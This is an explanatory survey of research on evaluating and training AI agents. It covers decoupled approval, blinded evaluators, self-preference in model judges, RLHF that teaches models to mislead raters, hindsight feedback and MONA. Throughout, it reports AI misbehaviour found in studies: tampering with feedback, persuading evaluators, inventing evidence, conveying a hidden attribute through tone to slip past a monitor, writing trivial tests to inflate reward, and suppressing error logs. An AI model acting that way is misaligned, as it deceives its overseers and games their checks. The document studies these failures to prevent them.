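A design called decoupled approval keeps the human rating but disconnects it from the action that might corrupt it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses agents that interfere with their own feedback, for example by pressing a button that raises every score.

Suppose the agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. If the supervisor rates whatever the agent does, tampering earns 10 and work earns 1, so training teaches the agent to tamper. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same set of probabilities, carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. If it tampers half the time, ratings rise by 5 on average, whichever action is being rated. Work then averages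 6 and tampering 5, so work still rates 1 higher, as it deserves, and training favours it.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. Movable blocks stored the feedback, so an agent could change its score by pushing them. They compared two learning methods, Q-learning and policy gradients, with and without decoupling:

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
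|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that blocks could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain by tampering, so its 6% tampering rate was probably accidental. Most of the improvement came from approval itself. An approval rating already takes an action's later consequences into account, so these agents maximised only the next rating and had no reason to look for blocks. They still tampered when they came across blocks on the way to the apples, and decoupling removed much of this remaining tampering. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector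 missed in 46% of episodes.

The results come from two training runs per method, and a program rather than a person supplied the approval. The more serious limitation is that the mathematics assumes tampering raises all ratings equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise their own ratings in particular.

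Persuasion often works this way. If an agent's notes convince the engineer that large batches of changes are a sign of skill, she will rate large batches higher but not other work. In the example above, suppose tampering adds 10 only when the supervisor is rating tampering. An agent that tampers 5% of the time then gets an average rating of 0.5 for tampering, which is less than the 1 it gets for work. If it tampers more than 10% of the time, tampering rates higher than work, and training makes tampering even more common. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can still help while such actions are rare, but a model that has already learned to persuade may start above the threshold.

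Decoupling is also demanding for the supervisor, who has to judge actions that nobody carries out. The engineer would have to rate a rewrite of the login system from a proposal alone, which could itself be persuasive.

### Following the arrows to the reward

Researchers can compare these designs with a causal influence diagram, a drawing in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark the agent's decision and its reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that recommends posts and earns reward from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks, so the program can gain by changing those opinions even if its designers only wanted it to match them.

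An agent can have a motive to influence something only if a causal path leads from its decision to that thing, and from there to its reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) checked only for the second half of the path. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objected that this test includes events the agent can't affect. A farming robot might benefit from rain, for example, but it has no motive to influence the weather, which it can't change. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) makes the same point about intention, since an agent can't cause an outcome, intentionally or otherwise, if no causal path leads to it from the agent's decision.

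Applied to the people who read an agent's work, the test gives these results:

| Design | Can the output change the reader's opinion? | Can that opinion change the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed inspection | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual Oracle | Yes, if she reads it | No |
| Low-bandwidth Oracle | Yes, but only through a listed answer | Yes, if her judgment or actions affect the score |
| Boxed agent, operator inside | Yes | Yes |
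| Boxed agent, people outside | Yes, after the door opens | No, the episode is over |
| Decoupled approval | Yes | Yes, but the effect cancels if all ratings shift equally |

If the chain is broken, no agent that maximises this reward can gain by influencing the reader, however clever it is. An unbroken chain is weaker evidence because it shows only that a motive is possible. The strength of that motive depends on numbers that the diagram doesn't contain.

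The diagram also leaves out how the agent learns. Uesato and colleagues found that omitting one correction from their Q-learning method raised tampering from 12% to 19%. The feedback was defined the same way in both versions, so a diagram showing only the feedback would be identical for both.

### Agents that want something other than this reward

All these guarantees apply to an agent that maximizes only its reward in the current episode. Suppose a counterfactual Oracle also maximized next month's scores. It could use today's answer to persuade readers to ask easier questions in future. The Oracle gets no reward for today's answer once someone reads it, so the attempt would not lower today's reward.

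Ordinary training methods mostly adjust a model to do better within each episode, so they do little to encourage it to influence readers for an advantage in later episodes. But developers also compare versions over weeks and keep those with the best scores. A version that had obtained easier questions would score well, whether or not anyone intended to reward that. To prevent this, developers would have to choose the questions independently of anything the model had told its readers.

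A trained system may not be pursuing its reward. Everitt and colleagues (2019) call an agent's utility "a kind of fiction", because after training the system often runs a fixed program and receives no reward. Treating it as a reward maximiser is useful as long as that predicts what it does. A language model that learned from human writing, and then from years of human judgments, may flatter its readers out of something like habit. Rewarding it only for unread answers removes the incentive to flatter, but creates an incentive to stop only if the flattery makes the checked part of the answer worse.

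Good scores during training can't rule out that a system is trying to make the automatic checker record a high score rather than to answer accurately. As long as neither kind of system can tamper with the checker, both do best by answering accurately, and their records look the same. They would behave differently only if they could tamper with the checker.

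## Which facts should be hidden from the evaluator, and does hiding them help?

Most designs that remove an agent's motive to influence its readers do so by taking human opinion out of the reward. For a task like the login system, the company wants that opinion. Masking keeps it in the reward and hides only certain facts that could sway the engineer. Most of these facts could also help her, so the company has to decide which do more harm than good.

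### Six facts a company can hide

| Hidden fact | Bias or steering this prevents | What the evaluator loses |
|---|---|---|
| The system's identity | Favouring a supplier, a reputation or a related model | Knowledge of the faults this model usually makes |
| The experimental condition, such as "new version" | Finding the improvement she hopes for | The chance to notice that someone ran the wrong version |
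| The running score | Rating the code to match its test results | Early warning that a test is broken |
| The pass mark | Nudging borderline work over the line | Knowing which cases deserve a second look |
| Other evaluators' votes | Copying a colleague whom the agent has already won over | Her colleagues' corrections |
| The system's own account of its work | Being persuaded by the summary | Instructions, assumptions and admitted faults |

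A model's name is easy to delete, but other details can reveal its identity. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) hid the vendor from clinicians who compared medical answers. It treated the comparison of answers with citations as secondary, because each tool's choice of sources and citation style might reveal who built it. Removing citations helps hide the vendor, but it also makes the answers harder for clinicians to verify.

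Rewriting can disguise a recognisable style, but it risks changing the content. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), raters compared rewritten medical notes with the originals. They flagged three clinically significant changes across 30 notes from AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, and none across 30 notes from doctors. The numbers are small, but rewriting introduces a new bias if it damages one side's work more than the other's.

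It can also be hard to tell whether hiding a fact has removed prejudice or knowledge. *Poli-Bias* (2026) had language models judge material about international conflicts, with and without the countries' names. Hiding the names reduced the share of pairs favouring Israel from 78% to 50%, but the share favouring Ukraine only from 82% to 72%. The experiment can't distinguish whether the names triggered prior opinions or let the models use relevant facts about the world.

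Hiding the experimental condition often means hiding much of the evidence. *Everything but the Software* (2026) gave judges of AI-built software the requirements and the results of running it, but withheld the source code, transcripts and usage logs. The software's performance could still hint at how it was made. With only this evidence, our engineer could check whether a blank password still works, but not whether anyone could maintain the code.

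Seeing scores or verdicts can anchor an evaluator. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) used language models to grade descriptions of short films about moving triangles. An audit found that the grading instructions included the score range expected from people, which human graders had never seen. This pulled the grades upward and made the comparison with people partly circular. Ahmad (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, kept the answers the same and varied only the example verdicts shown to a judge. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate rose by about 30 percentage points on one dataset and 20 on another. Examples that were mostly rejections caused no matching drop.

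The obvious remedy is to hide each evaluator's marks from the others, as *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) did with its four raters. Evaluators can still discuss beforehand what the marks mean, using practice cases that don't count.

The agent's own account is the hardest to do without. *BiasScope* (2026) describes how a language model's rating of the same text can change when it is told that experts have polished it, and *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that people's ratings of AI models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. But a summary may also include instructions for running the code or disclose a missing feature. The company could show it to the engineer only after she has recorded a mark. If she then raises her mark from 60 to 75, the company knows that the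 summary added 15 points, but not whether it informed or misled her.

The evaluator should still see the assignment. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares judges that see only an output with judges that also see the requirements it must meet. In one case, the first group gets a worked solution to a maths problem without the problem. These judges can check the arithmetic but can't tell whether the solution answers the right question.

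### A pass mark of 70 and a hidden offset

Suppose the company runs its agent on ten tasks. Automatic tests score each run out of 100, and the average must reach 70. Evaluators read the transcripts first and may discard a run as invalid, for example if the test server failed.

The scores are 86, 82, 78, 75, 74, 70, 66, 62, 50 and 42. The server restarted briefly during the runs that scored 82, 74 and 42, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that matters. A program now adds one secret number between −15 and +15 to every score, much as physicists do with a secret offset. Here the number is −9:

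| Runs discarded | True average | Average shown to evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 59.5 |
| All three with a restart | 69.6 | 60.6 |
| Only the one that scored 42 | 71.4 | 62.4 |

Without the offset, an evaluator who hopes for a pass could examine the worst run, find the restart, discard the run and stop looking. The restart would be a defensible reason to discard it, but the agent would pass only because she didn't check the other two runs for restarts. With the offset, she sees an average of 59.5 and can infer only that the true average is between 44.5 and 74.5. She can't see whether discarding a run turns a failure into a pass, so she can't use that to decide when to stop looking. The program removes the offset once the evaluators have frozen the list of valid runs.

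The offset protects choices that depend on where the average stands relative to 70, but not the choice of which run to discard. The run that scored 42 is still visibly the worst, and dropping it still adds 2.9 points. Separate offsets for each run wouldn't help much, because with a limit of 15 points, the 42 could appear as at most 57 and the 86 as at least 71. To prevent this kind of favouritism, the company would have to hide the scores completely until the evaluators had decided which runs were valid.

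As in physics, the range of possible offsets also has to be wide enough to hide the result. Whatever the secret number was, a displayed average below 55 would mean the agent had failed, and one above 85 would mean it had passed. With a true average of 68.5, the displayed average falls outside those limits in one draw out of 20. If the true average were 90, the evaluators would usually know that the agent had passed.

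None of this helps if the agent can persuade the evaluators through the transcript. Suppose the agent ends its worst run with a note blaming the restart for ruining its work, and the evaluators believe it. They discard that run, the true average rises to 71.4, and the agent passes whatever the offset is. Or suppose the evaluators award the scores themselves and give ten extra points for a confident summary. Removing the offset doesn't remove those points. The company would do better to hide the agent's note and have someone decide from the server's log which restarts count.

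### Do language models favour their own work?

Hiding the author's name prevents any bias the name causes, which can be large when the judge is a language model. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that putting false model names on texts shifted judges' preferences by up to 50 percentage points. The name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of which model had written the text. The bias seems to come more from the models' reputations than from judges favoring themselves.

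*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) isolated self-preference by removing both reputation and writing style. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The models wrote no text, but a simple program could still identify a model from its choices half the time, against 10% by chance.

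The same ten models then judged the selections on a scale from 1 to 7. Without labels, eight of them gave their own selections only 0.003 points more than other models' selections, after adjustment for quality and each judge's strictness. The other two judges gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores, and including them raises the figure to 0.18. Next, Chae and colleagues took selections that a judge had rated about equally and labelled them either "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. The labels affected all ten judges. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.9 and the others 4.5, regardless of which model had made them.

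Hiding the label was enough to remove the bias in this experiment, but not in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), where the judges read full answers. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing any names. Ansari and colleagues compared the place each judge gave its own answer with the average place the other seven gave it. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. When the researchers revealed the names for 200 of the questions, this preference shrank slightly, by 0.094 places.

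The quality of the answers can't explain this preference, because all the judges ranked the same ones. A judge may find text in its own style more familiar and therefore better. It may also apply the same tastes when judging as when writing. For example, a model that thinks a good answer should list every side effect will write such answers and also reward them. The story experiment suggests that style is the cause, because the preference disappeared even though each selection still reflected its maker's taste. But choosing ingredients for a story is very different from answering a doctor, so the result may not carry over.

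Some measured self-preference comes from a judge's inability to recognise wrong answers. On a hard question, a judge may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell that it is wrong, and would have chosen another model's wrong answer just as readily. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reports self-preference before and after correcting for this. For five judges of maths answers, the figures ranged from 16% to 47% before the correction and from −7% to 19% after it. For two of the five, chance could explain all or nearly all of what remained.

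Even labels don't always affect scores. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), four models judged plans for defending computer networks. Swapping the names on the plans changed the scores given to plans labeled with the judge's own name by an average of 0.0 over 108 comparisons.

Hiding names from language-model judges is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and sometimes prevents a large bias. It can't remove a preference that comes from the text itself, for which Ansari and colleagues recommend a panel of judges from different model families. It also doesn't stop people from writing outputs designed to manipulate automated judges.

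### Psychiatrists who didn't know what they were comparing

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually thorough blinded evaluation of two versions of a Google language model that interviewed psychiatric patients, one before and one after training on simulated interviews. Thirty-two psychiatrists played the patients. Each of 60 cases went to both versions, in random order and at least 48 hours apart, and the psychiatrist playing the patient didn't know which version was which.

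Fifteen other psychiatrists scored the 120 transcripts. The researchers told them only that the study compared two conversational systems, and withheld the hypothesis, the training method and which version they expected to do better. The researchers also replaced the names with random codes, gave all the transcripts the same formatting and removed the turn counts. No psychiatrist scored both interviews from the same case, and none knew that the interviews came in pairs. They received the correct diagnosis and treatment for each case because they needed these to judge the work. Before starting, they scored five practice transcripts and discussed them in a 90-minute video call.

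The trained version scored higher in 46 of the 60 cases (77%), but its interviews had a median of 60 turns by the AI, compared with 8 for the original. Nobody could hide this difference in length without cutting up the transcripts, and a psychiatrist who had read a few could easily have told the two versions apart.

Schmidgall and colleagues therefore checked whether the trained version gained more when its interview was longer by a wider margin. The correlation was weak (0.18, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.43). This is only some reassurance, because the correlation would have been zero if every long interview had earned the same undeserved bonus, whether it was 30 turns longer or 80. The better protection was that the psychiatrists didn't know which kind of interview the researchers hoped would win. Length is also partly a legitimate signal, since asking more questions is part of a good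 interview.

In the same project, the trained model may also have learned what its judge scores highly, which blinding couldn't fix. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the rewards during training. When it judged simulated interviews, it put the trained version ahead by 0.270 on a 0-to-1 scale, while a judge from OpenAI put that version ahead by only 0.165. Some of that gap may come from how the two judges use the scale, but some may come from what the model learned about Gemini's scoring. The model would have used that knowledge in every interview, with or without a name attached.

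### A rater who was also an author

The second evaluation was much smaller but checked the rater more closely. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) wanted an AI system to propose crystals with "flat bands", a pattern in the energies of electrons that can accompany unusual magnetism or superconductivity. They guided the system with experts' preferences and compared its proposals with those of the unguided version.

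Each comparison showed two band diagrams side by side, one from each version. The rater chose one or declared a tie, without knowing which version had produced each diagram. A computer randomised which diagram appeared on the left, and nobody looked at any result until all the votes had been cast. The rater preferred the guided version in 150 of 231 decided comparisons, or 65%. Counting each of the 98 ties as half a win lowers the figure to 60.5%.

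Okabe and colleagues had registered three checks in advance and applied them to this evaluation and two similar ones:

| Check | Result in the main evaluation | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Did the choices drift over time? | No detectable drift (p = 0.82) | Fatigue, or learning to recognise a version |
| Did secretly repeated comparisons get the same answer? | Yes, 13 out of 13 | Careless or random choices |
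| Did the rater favour one side of the screen? | 49.4% for one side | A habit unrelated to the crystals |

These results show that the rater was careful and consistent, but not that the rater was blind. Someone who recognised the guided version from the first comparison onward and always favoured it would pass all three checks, because their choices would be steady over time and identical on repetition, and the random placement would divide them evenly between left and right. This matters because the rater was one of the authors and knew what the team hoped to find.

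The guided version also scored better on a numerical measure of flatness in 57% of the same pairs. Hope for a particular result can't bias a formula, so this supports the direction of the finding. The margin is smaller than the rater's, but that doesn't prove the rater was biased, because the project assumes that experts notice things the formula doesn't measure.

A more direct check is to ask raters what they think they are looking at. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers of research proposals mark each one as a real paper, AI-generated or impossible to tell. However, raters can guess correctly without any leak. If the guided version really is better in 65% of pairs, a rater who always guesses that the better crystal is the guided one will be right 65% of the time. Collecting the guesses before the raters judge quality, or asking for their reasons, helps distinguish this from a leak.

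Sometimes the outcome under review reveals the fact that was meant to be hidden. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, asked three experts to review research by AI agents without telling them whether people had supervised it. They found critical failures in 16% of supervised runs and 72% of unsupervised ones. But a supervised run could end with a person's documented refusal to approve the study, which identified the run as supervised. The rules counted these refusals as successes, so runs that could not be blinded affected the comparison.

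### Medicine's two answers

Medicine has studied blinding for much longer, and its best evidence conflicts. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) collected trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome, usually a subjective one such as how well a patient could function. In the 21 trials of the main analysis, unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's benefit by 36% on average, measured by the odds ratio. If blinded assessors found that a treatment multiplied the odds of a bad outcome by 0.80, unblinded assessors would typically have found about 0.51.

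The two groups of assessors nevertheless agreed about most patients, and their disagreements about a few patients per trial were enough to cause the bias. An unblinded evaluator could likewise agree with a blinded one on nearly every transcript and still change which agent wins.

The MetaBLIND study by Moustgaard and colleagues (2020), *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, found no such effect. It compared blinded with unblinded trials of similar treatments, using 142 meta-analyses that covered 1,153 trials. For subjective outcomes judged by assessors, the ratio of their estimated treatment effects was 1.01, where 1 means no difference. This result is compatible with an average bias of perhaps 15%, but not 36%.

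Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial, so the patients and treatments were the same. However, few trials use both kinds of assessor, and those that do may be the ones where researchers already feared bias. MetaBLIND compared blinded trials with unblinded ones, which let it cover more ordinary trials. But it could have missed a real effect, because those trials may differ in many other ways and published reports don't always make clear who was blind.

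The within-trial comparison is more convincing evidence that knowing the treatment can change a judgment, but MetaBLIND is a good reason to doubt that it does so by a third in the typical trial. An engineer who has a favourite supplier and reads code for quality is more like the assessors in the first study, because her judgment is subjective and she prefers one result. A company can test the effect directly instead of relying on this analogy, by giving the same transcripts to two groups of evaluators, one with the names and one without. Medical researchers can rarely test it so easily.

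### Blinding the analysis or fixing it beforehand

A company could also have its evaluators commit to their rules before they see any results. Psychologists call this preregistration. Researchers publish their analysis plan in advance so that they can't adjust it to get the answer they want. But real data often contain things the plan doesn't cover.

Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers (2023), in *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project*, compared preregistration with analysis blinding of the kind physicists use. The project gave 120 teams the same data and questions about religion and well-being. 61 teams preregistered their analysis, and 59 worked on blinded data first. The blinded teams departed from their plans less often, and when they did, they changed fewer things. The evidence for this was strong, with a Bayes factor of about 71, meaning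 that the results were about 71 times as likely if blinding reduced departures as if it didn't. Both methods took about the same amount of time.

This experiment measured how well teams kept to their plans, not whether they got the right answer, but it suggests how a hidden offset could help evaluators of AI systems. An engineer who writes her rules for invalid runs before seeing any transcripts may not anticipate a server restarting mid-run. If she reads the transcripts with the scores disguised, she can write a rule for restarts before she knows whether it helps the agent pass.

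## What does a system learn when it is judged late or on partial evidence?

Blinding and delay protect the verdict on a single run, but developers also train models on thousands of verdicts. Over that many verdicts, an evaluator's random errors tend to cancel out, while the model can learn the errors she makes regularly.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly more often.

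The raters normally see only finished outputs, so RLHF already uses a form of delayed inspection, but training can still strengthen one-shot influence.

### More convincing, but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in training not designed to produce it, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a coding puzzle, and hidden tests, 34 per puzzle on average, showed whether the program worked.

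Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes per answer and ten per program. They could run the programs on their own tests, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Nobody told them which outputs came from the trained model, so their inspection was blinded as well as delayed.

| Task, and what the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
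|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the chatbot users' preferences. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

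The evaluators were still careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. The programs were also harder to read, so the evaluators depended more on testing. In the reading task, the trained model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less when arguing for a wrong answer.

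As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Those models gave more correct outputs, and their mistakes misled people far less often. The flawed reward therefore seems to be the cause, rather than training itself.

### A judge that never saw the story

The reading results now look much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the text that the questions were about. The model in training received the text, but the software cut it off so early that 86–88% of the shortened versions didn't contain enough information to settle the question.

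If a model can't find the right answer and the model judging it can't recognise that answer, training can only make the first model more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the model learned to pick the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment reward had risen while accuracy fell. They blame the missing text for the original result, but when they cut the texts again and kept the other changes, that pattern did not return, even though accuracy stayed close to guessing. The newer model or the reasoning step must have mattered too. They also tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators.

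Wen's team replied in a second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they had deliberately withheld the text from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. That situation is reasonable to study, but the original paper presents its training as standard practice and doesn't mention the omission. Unlike the reward model, the evaluators in the final test had the text.

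The programming result is more credible. The software cut off about a third of the puzzles and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Even so, the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if these problems explained most of the effect.

They don't doubt the general danger either, and say it has already occurred in products trained on users' feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a simulated shop. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top rating, but empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements all became more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes one mechanism. If raters tend to prefer answers that accept their premises, the reward model learns to reward agreement, and training then increases agreement with false premises too.

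The reading task was an accidental experiment on masking, because the answers were judged without the text. Only the text could show which answers were right, so training rewarded whatever sounded right without it.

### Asking the customer after the purchase

The obvious remedy is to let evaluators see the outcome before they give a rating, which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call hindsight feedback in *RLHS*. They argue that an ordinary rating contains a forecast. A customer who has just talked to a shopping assistant rates it partly on how good she expects her purchase to be, and the assistant has shaped that expectation. Training on her rating therefore rewards the assistant for making her too optimistic.

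Making people live through bad purchases would be slow and unkind, so Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences. The procedure runs as follows:

1. A simulated customer asks the assistant about three products whose features she can't see.
2. She buys one of them or walks away.
3. Another language model, the world model, supplies the outcome, such as whether the television she bought has the resolution she needed.
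4. She rates the assistant with that outcome in view.

The third step works only if the world model isn't given the conversation. A false promise of a sharp picture may still persuade the customer to buy, but it can't make the simulated television any sharper. The simulation can even be somewhat inaccurate, because the assistant gains nothing by making claims that the outcome will contradict.

Liang and colleagues compared training on hindsight feedback with training on immediate feedback, meaning ratings given straight after the conversation. They scored each outcome by its true value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scored 1. Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true value fell below zero. Both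 rose under hindsight feedback. In one example, a customer wanted an 8K screen, which no product had. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that two products had one, while the assistant trained on hindsight feedback said that none did.

A language model supplied all the ratings during training, but 200 people then tried out the finished assistants:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
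|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for an engineer who approves code at hour 40. Customers couldn't tell the assistants apart on the day, even though one was costing them money.

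Both groups of ratings came after the conversation ended, so waiting alone gave no protection. The improvement came from adding one fact, whether the product met the customer's requirement, which was unusually easy to supply. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages, as those of a login system do.

Some developers are moving towards faster feedback instead. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, built simulated users that produce private thoughts and a rating after every turn of a conversation. Training on those ratings worked as well as training with a separate judge model and used less than half the computing power. But these ratings are immediate reactions, and the shopping experiment is a reason to check whether they match what users think later.

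### Exploits that take two steps

Rewarding outcomes has its own danger, because an agent can shape how others measure them. Suppose the coding agent first writes tests for the login system and then writes code, which the company scores on those tests. The engineer rates the tests for accuracy but can't easily tell whether they cover enough cases. With invented figures:

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
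|---|---|---|
| Engineer's rating of the tests | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Share of the tests that the code later passes | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Total reward | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. It therefore favours writing trivial tests, because they make the next step easy. Neither step looks outrageous by itself, and the engineer may never notice the connection between them.

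*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. Its remedy, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits an action only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of its later usefulness. In the example, writing the tests earns 0.8 or 0.6, with nothing added for the code that follows, so training favours thorough tests. The agent can still learn to work towards distant goals, but only through steps whose usefulness the overseer can foresee.

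Researchers tested MONA on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash by having it write tests and then code to pass them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all expected the same answer, and then wrote poor code that passed them. It earned a high measured reward but scored low on separate, high-quality tests. Under MONA, the ratings were identical, but the measured reward was lower and the code was better.

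In their second experiment, the model first summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote a favourable summary that mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an otherwise identical English applicant, it wrote an unfavourable one stating that she had very little money to spare. The monitor flagged neither summary. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

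The third experiment was a small grid game in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives final cheating rates, taken from the project's published data, of 91.5% under ordinary training and 0% under MONA.

### What step-by-step approval costs

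MONA gives up strategies that work but that no overseer would have approved in advance. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An agent that earns credit only for moves its overseer expects to work would probably never learn to play it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought this sacrifice unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead.

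MONA also does not prevent exploits that fit into one step. An agent can write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, or persuade the engineer that a poor step is promising. Under MONA, her forecast is part of the reward, so the agent still gains by influencing it.

The forecast has to come from a person's or model's expectations, not from what happened. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan task by replacing the overseer's forecast: they had a separate, frozen model make the decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. As in decoupled approval, the agent couldn't coordinate with its own later actions. The exploit still came back, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model.

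Good forecasts may also be hard to produce at scale. In the original grid game experiment, approval came from an exact calculation of how useful each move was. Heath replaced this with approval from a program trained on examples. The best version never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. It trained for only 1,536 steps, while the original trained for about a million, and an agent that rarely completes the task has few chances to cheat. The result therefore doesn't show whether learned approval would stay safe with an agent that had become good at the game.

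### A log with the errors removed

An evaluator who waits before judging can still judge only the evidence she receives. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF rewards when the evaluator sees part of the evidence and fills in the rest with her own beliefs.

In their example, an agent installs some drivers and may then try to install a second program. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace. A log that ends after the drivers could then mean that the agent stopped there or that it hid a failure. Suppose she thinks the two equally likely:

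| What happened | True value | What the log shows | Value in her eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second installation succeeded | 11 | A success | 11 |
| It failed, and the error is visible | −4 | An error | −4 |
| It failed, and the agent hid the error | −5 | Only the drivers | −2 |
| The agent stopped after the drivers | 1 | Only the drivers | −2 |

The −2 is the average of −5 and 1. If the installation works half the time, an agent that leaves errors visible is worth (11 − 4) / 2 = 3.5, and she judges it correctly. An agent that hides errors is worth (11 − 5) / 2 = 3.0, but she values it at (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5, so RLHF selects it.

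Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent's behavior looks better to the evaluator than the best behavior would, and it makes the evaluator overestimate the result by more. The agent need not intend to deceive. In the example, hiding errors benefits the agent unless the evaluator believes that more than five in six such logs conceal a failure.

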